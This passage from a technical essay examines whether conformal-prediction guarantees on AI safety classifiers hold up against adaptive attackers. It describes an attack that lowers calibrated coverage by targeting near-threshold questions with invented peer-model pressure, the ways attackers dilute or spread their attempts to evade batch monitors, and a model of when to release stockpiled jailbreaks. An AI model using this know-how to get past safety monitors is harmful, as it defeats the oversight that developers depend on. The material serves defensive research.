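These methods are poorly suited to text. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the early ones all measured an alteration by its straight-line distance from the original, and words have no such distance. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) extends smoothing to discrete data. Certificates for text usually count changes instead of measuring distance. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) counts the positions at which two prompts have different characters.

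*CluCERT* (2025) covers attacks that substitute a limited number of words. It keeps a random selection of the words in a text, and if the selection leaves out every substituted word, the classifier receives the same input as it would have without the attack. This protection weakens quickly as the number of substitutions grows. If the method keeps 10 words of a 50-word prompt, it leaves out every substituted word about half the time when there are three, but only 8% of the time when there are ten. The certificate also relies on an independence approximation, so it is weaker than a strict guarantee.

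A bigger problem is that someone seeking harmful help has no reason to stay close to an original prompt. Attackers who alter an image want it to look unchanged, but they can replace every word of a prompt and keep its meaning. A limit loose enough to cover complete rewrites would make M so large that the safeguard blocked nearly everything. Gendler and colleagues warn that their guarantee may fail unless the limit on the alteration is correct and the unaltered inputs are exchangeable. Attackers who choose their own requests can violate both conditions.

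The developer could instead base the score on features that attackers can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies this approach to detecting intrusions in computer networks, where it allows an exact guarantee. Prompts offer few such features, because the attacker writes every word. The age of the account might be such a feature, though an attacker could buy an old account.

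### Guarantees for any sequence of attempts

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on alterations, because it corrects the threshold after every outcome and its bound holds for any sequence of attempts. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how little such a bound can guarantee. A safeguard that blocked everything on 95% of attempts and let everything through on the other 5% would satisfy it, much like the safeguard in the first section that switches off at random.

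The researchers' own method, MVP, rules this out by targeting the promised miss rate at every threshold it uses. It does the same within every group the developer names, even if the groups overlap. The method allows for an attacker who knows the scoring rule and everything that has happened so far, and who uses that knowledge to choose each new prompt.

MVP divides the possible thresholds into ranges. For each group and each range, it records how far the number of misses is above or below the target. When a prompt arrives, MVP combines the records of all the groups the prompt belongs to. It blocks the prompt if every range has had too many misses, and lets it through if every range has had too few. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring ranges, one with too many misses and one with too few, and picks at random between two thresholds on either side of their boundary.

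Those two thresholds are almost identical, so the prompt is treated almost the same way under either one. But the outcome goes into a different record depending on which threshold MVP picked. MVP sets the odds of picking each threshold so that the expected effects on the two records cancel, whatever prompt the attacker has chosen. This requires that scores rarely fall between the two thresholds, which a developer can ensure by adding a little random noise to the scores. The argument doesn't depend on the type of input, so it applies to text as well as to images.

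For a group and range with n attempts, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, nearly as fast as chance variation allows. But the constants in the theorem are large. With one group and 20 ranges, the theorem's bound on the error is still above 100 percentage points after 10,000 attempts in one range, so it guarantees nothing at that stage. Bastani and colleagues believe the bound's poor dependence on the number of groups and ranges comes from their proof, not the method.

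The method did much better in experiments. In one, the researchers forecast the volatility of stock returns and presented the cases in order of increasing score, so that a threshold based on past cases would always fail on the next one. Adaptive conformal inference reached its target by giving the widest possible interval on most days. A safeguard that did the same would block all traffic most of the time. MVP adjusted to the rising scores and gave intervals of the right width.

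Like adaptive conformal inference, MVP needs the outcome of each attempt before the next one arrives. Leong notes that labels usually don't arrive in real time in production safety systems, so a developer may take days or weeks to discover that a classifier has deteriorated. An attacker can make thousands of attempts in that time.

MVP aims for an exact rate, so it doesn't deliberately add caution as the methods for bounded changes do. But it doesn't limit false positives, and a classifier that can't recognise a new attack will have to block a lot of harmless traffic to maintain the guarantee. Aiming for an exact rate also means loosening the threshold after a run of stopped attempts, which gives attackers some influence over it. In adaptive conformal inference, the developer can prevent this by capping the working level without losing the upper limit on the miss rate.

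### An attack concentrated on a few cases

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) measured how much damage an attacker can do after calibration. They calibrated four small open models on multiple-choice questions so that the set of possible answers would include the right one 90% of the time. They then showed the models an invented conversation in which other AI models all gave the same wrong answer. The set then included the right answer only 74% of the time. This rate did not fall when the other models disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer.

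Coverage fell most on questions where the models' confidence had been just above the threshold. The researchers averaged the four models' answers into a single prediction. Its coverage on the tenth of questions just above the threshold fell from 87% to 47%, while its coverage on all questions fell only to 76%.

The attacker didn't need to know the right answers to find vulnerable questions. In one version, the attacker first asked every question normally, then targeted the 10% with the lowest reported confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%. Another attacker, without querying the system beforehand, used a different model to guess which questions were hard and reduced coverage by 36 points. Attacking a random 10% of questions reduced it by only 14 points.

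Because the first attacker targeted only a tenth of the questions, overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. A developer who saw that drop on a chart might ignore it. Kupiec's test, run on 1,000 answers with known outcomes, would detect the drop about 97% of the time, but it wouldn't show where the failures were. A regression that included the model's original confidence would probably show where they were.

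The standard repairs didn't work. Weighted conformal prediction gives every question a weight of 1, because the questions haven't changed. The developer could treat the invented conversation as part of the input, but an attacker can rewrite the conversation after seeing the developer's correction, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored overall coverage to 90%, but only by enlarging the sets from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. A system that acts alone only when the set contains a single answer would then have acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. The developer would also have to know in advance which questions the attacker would target.

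The models' vulnerability was partly predictable. Hu and Su measured how often each model changed its answer under pressure on one type of task and compared this with its coverage on another. Models that changed more answers had lower coverage in 35 of 42 comparisons between tasks, though the median correlation was moderate (−0.49). A model's confidence when answering alone did not predict its vulnerability. The largest model they tested was the most confident, but its coverage on the targeted tenth fell to 30%.

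Hu and Su count a wrong exam answer as a failure and leave tests on safety data to future work. Their result is most relevant to monitors that read text an attacker can write, such as a language model that judges a whole conversation or the messages between several AI agents. The size of the effect there is unknown.

### Predictors that attackers know about

Attackers may also learn which features a developer uses to predict misses. Economists have discussed a similar problem with forecasts of financial risk. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, compares risk managers with weather forecasters. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of losses changes what banks buy and sell, and so changes the losses.

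During the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, which pushed many institutions past their risk limits at once. Because these institutions used similar models, they sold similar assets, and prices moved even further. Daníelsson connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship breaks down when people use it for policy.

His later lecture slides, *Backtesting And Stresstesting* (2025), apply the count test to historical simulation, which bases VaR directly on past returns. On the S&P 500 index, the model passed for 1998 to 2006 with a p-value of 0.82, but failed decisively when the data ran to 2009. Its good record didn't carry over to the crisis, though this doesn't show that using the model caused it.

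The argument applies more strongly to safeguards in one respect, because attackers are trying to cause the failure, whereas the banks of 1998 made things worse by accident. But a predictor can also stop working because the safeguard has improved. In the first section's example, reducing the scarce language's miss rate to that of the other attempts would cut the total from 100 misses to 25, and the language would no longer predict misses. If attackers abandoned the language for some other weakness, the language would also stop predicting misses, but the total might stay at 100. A developer therefore needs to track the overall miss rate as well as the predictor's accuracy.

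A predictor probably keeps working longer when the feature it relies on is harder for attackers to avoid. They can easily reword a prompt, but changing its subject is harder because somebody who wants a particular answer has to ask about it at some point. A predictor based on subject should therefore outlast one based on phrasing, though this is a guess from attackers' incentives and not a measured result.

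The developer can check whether the predictor still works while keeping every blocked prompt blocked. When the predictor causes the system to block a prompt, the developer can run the rest of the system on that prompt privately and record whether the attempt would have succeeded. Without these private runs, the log would have no outcomes for the prompts with the highest predicted risk.

### Looking at many prompts together

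Attackers who learn by trial and error need many attempts, and the attempts may stand out as a group even if each one looks ordinary. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) cites evidence that attackers who repeatedly revise their prompts can get past even the strongest defences that check exchanges one at a time. It proposes using a two-sample test to check whether a batch of incoming prompts differs from an attack-free reference batch by more than chance would explain.

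This version compares the model's internal states and finds the features that differ most, which gives a reviewer somewhere to start after an alarm. It detected a collection of attacks against a Llama 3 model significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. The attacks separated into two groups, those that surround a request with other text and those that make it directly.

The main difficulty is that harmless traffic dilutes the attacks. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts and half of an attacker's prompts have some feature. In a batch of 10,000 harmless prompts, about 100 would have the feature. If 100 of the 10,000 were attack prompts, about 149 would have it, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. If only 10 were attack prompts, about 105 would have it, which could easily be chance. In general, attacks that are ten times as diluted take a hundred times as many prompts to detect.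 Batching by account reduces the dilution until the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, which takes time and money.

The test also needs reference data collected before attackers were active, because any attack prompts in it would count as normal. Batches can also differ for harmless reasons, since a new product or a school term can change what people ask. Leong's monitor had the same problem with varied harmless traffic. Batch monitoring therefore doesn't restore the conformal bound, but it could shorten how long an attacker can experiment unnoticed.

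### Attacks that nobody has used yet

No monitor can detect a method that its inventor is saving for later. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that skilled attackers have a reason to wait, because using a method now makes the developer more likely to discover and block it, and a later model may be more useful to them.

The essay makes this precise with a simple model. Let h be the method's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months in which the capabilities of AI models double. If each doubling adds one unit to the value of misuse, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

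U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

This is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at Δ = 0 if that value is negative. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, based on estimates by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. An attacker then gains by waiting if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of one year, the best delay is 13 months, and waiting that long makes the method worth 1.9 times as much on average as using it now.

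The conclusion depends mostly on the half-life, which nobody knows for secret methods. For software flaws, the essay cites an estimate that half remain undisclosed for about five years. Evidence from Google's Gemma models suggests a shorter half-life, since at most 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. At that rate, an attacker would benefit from waiting for the next generation only if attacking it were more than 12 times as valuable as attacking the current one. But an automated search found those attacks, and a method devised by a skilled person may be more likely to survive an update.

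The essay also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers fix what they find. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling attack methods, but offers no direct evidence. Value may also grow by more or less than the one unit per doubling that the essay assumes.

If the argument is right, a safeguard could pass every test on its log because the log doesn't yet include attacks by the best attackers. The developer couldn't predict their method, but it would have some idea of the timing, because these attackers are waiting for a major release. It could therefore have people read more of the traffic in the weeks after each major release and include the release dates in its tests for a step change.
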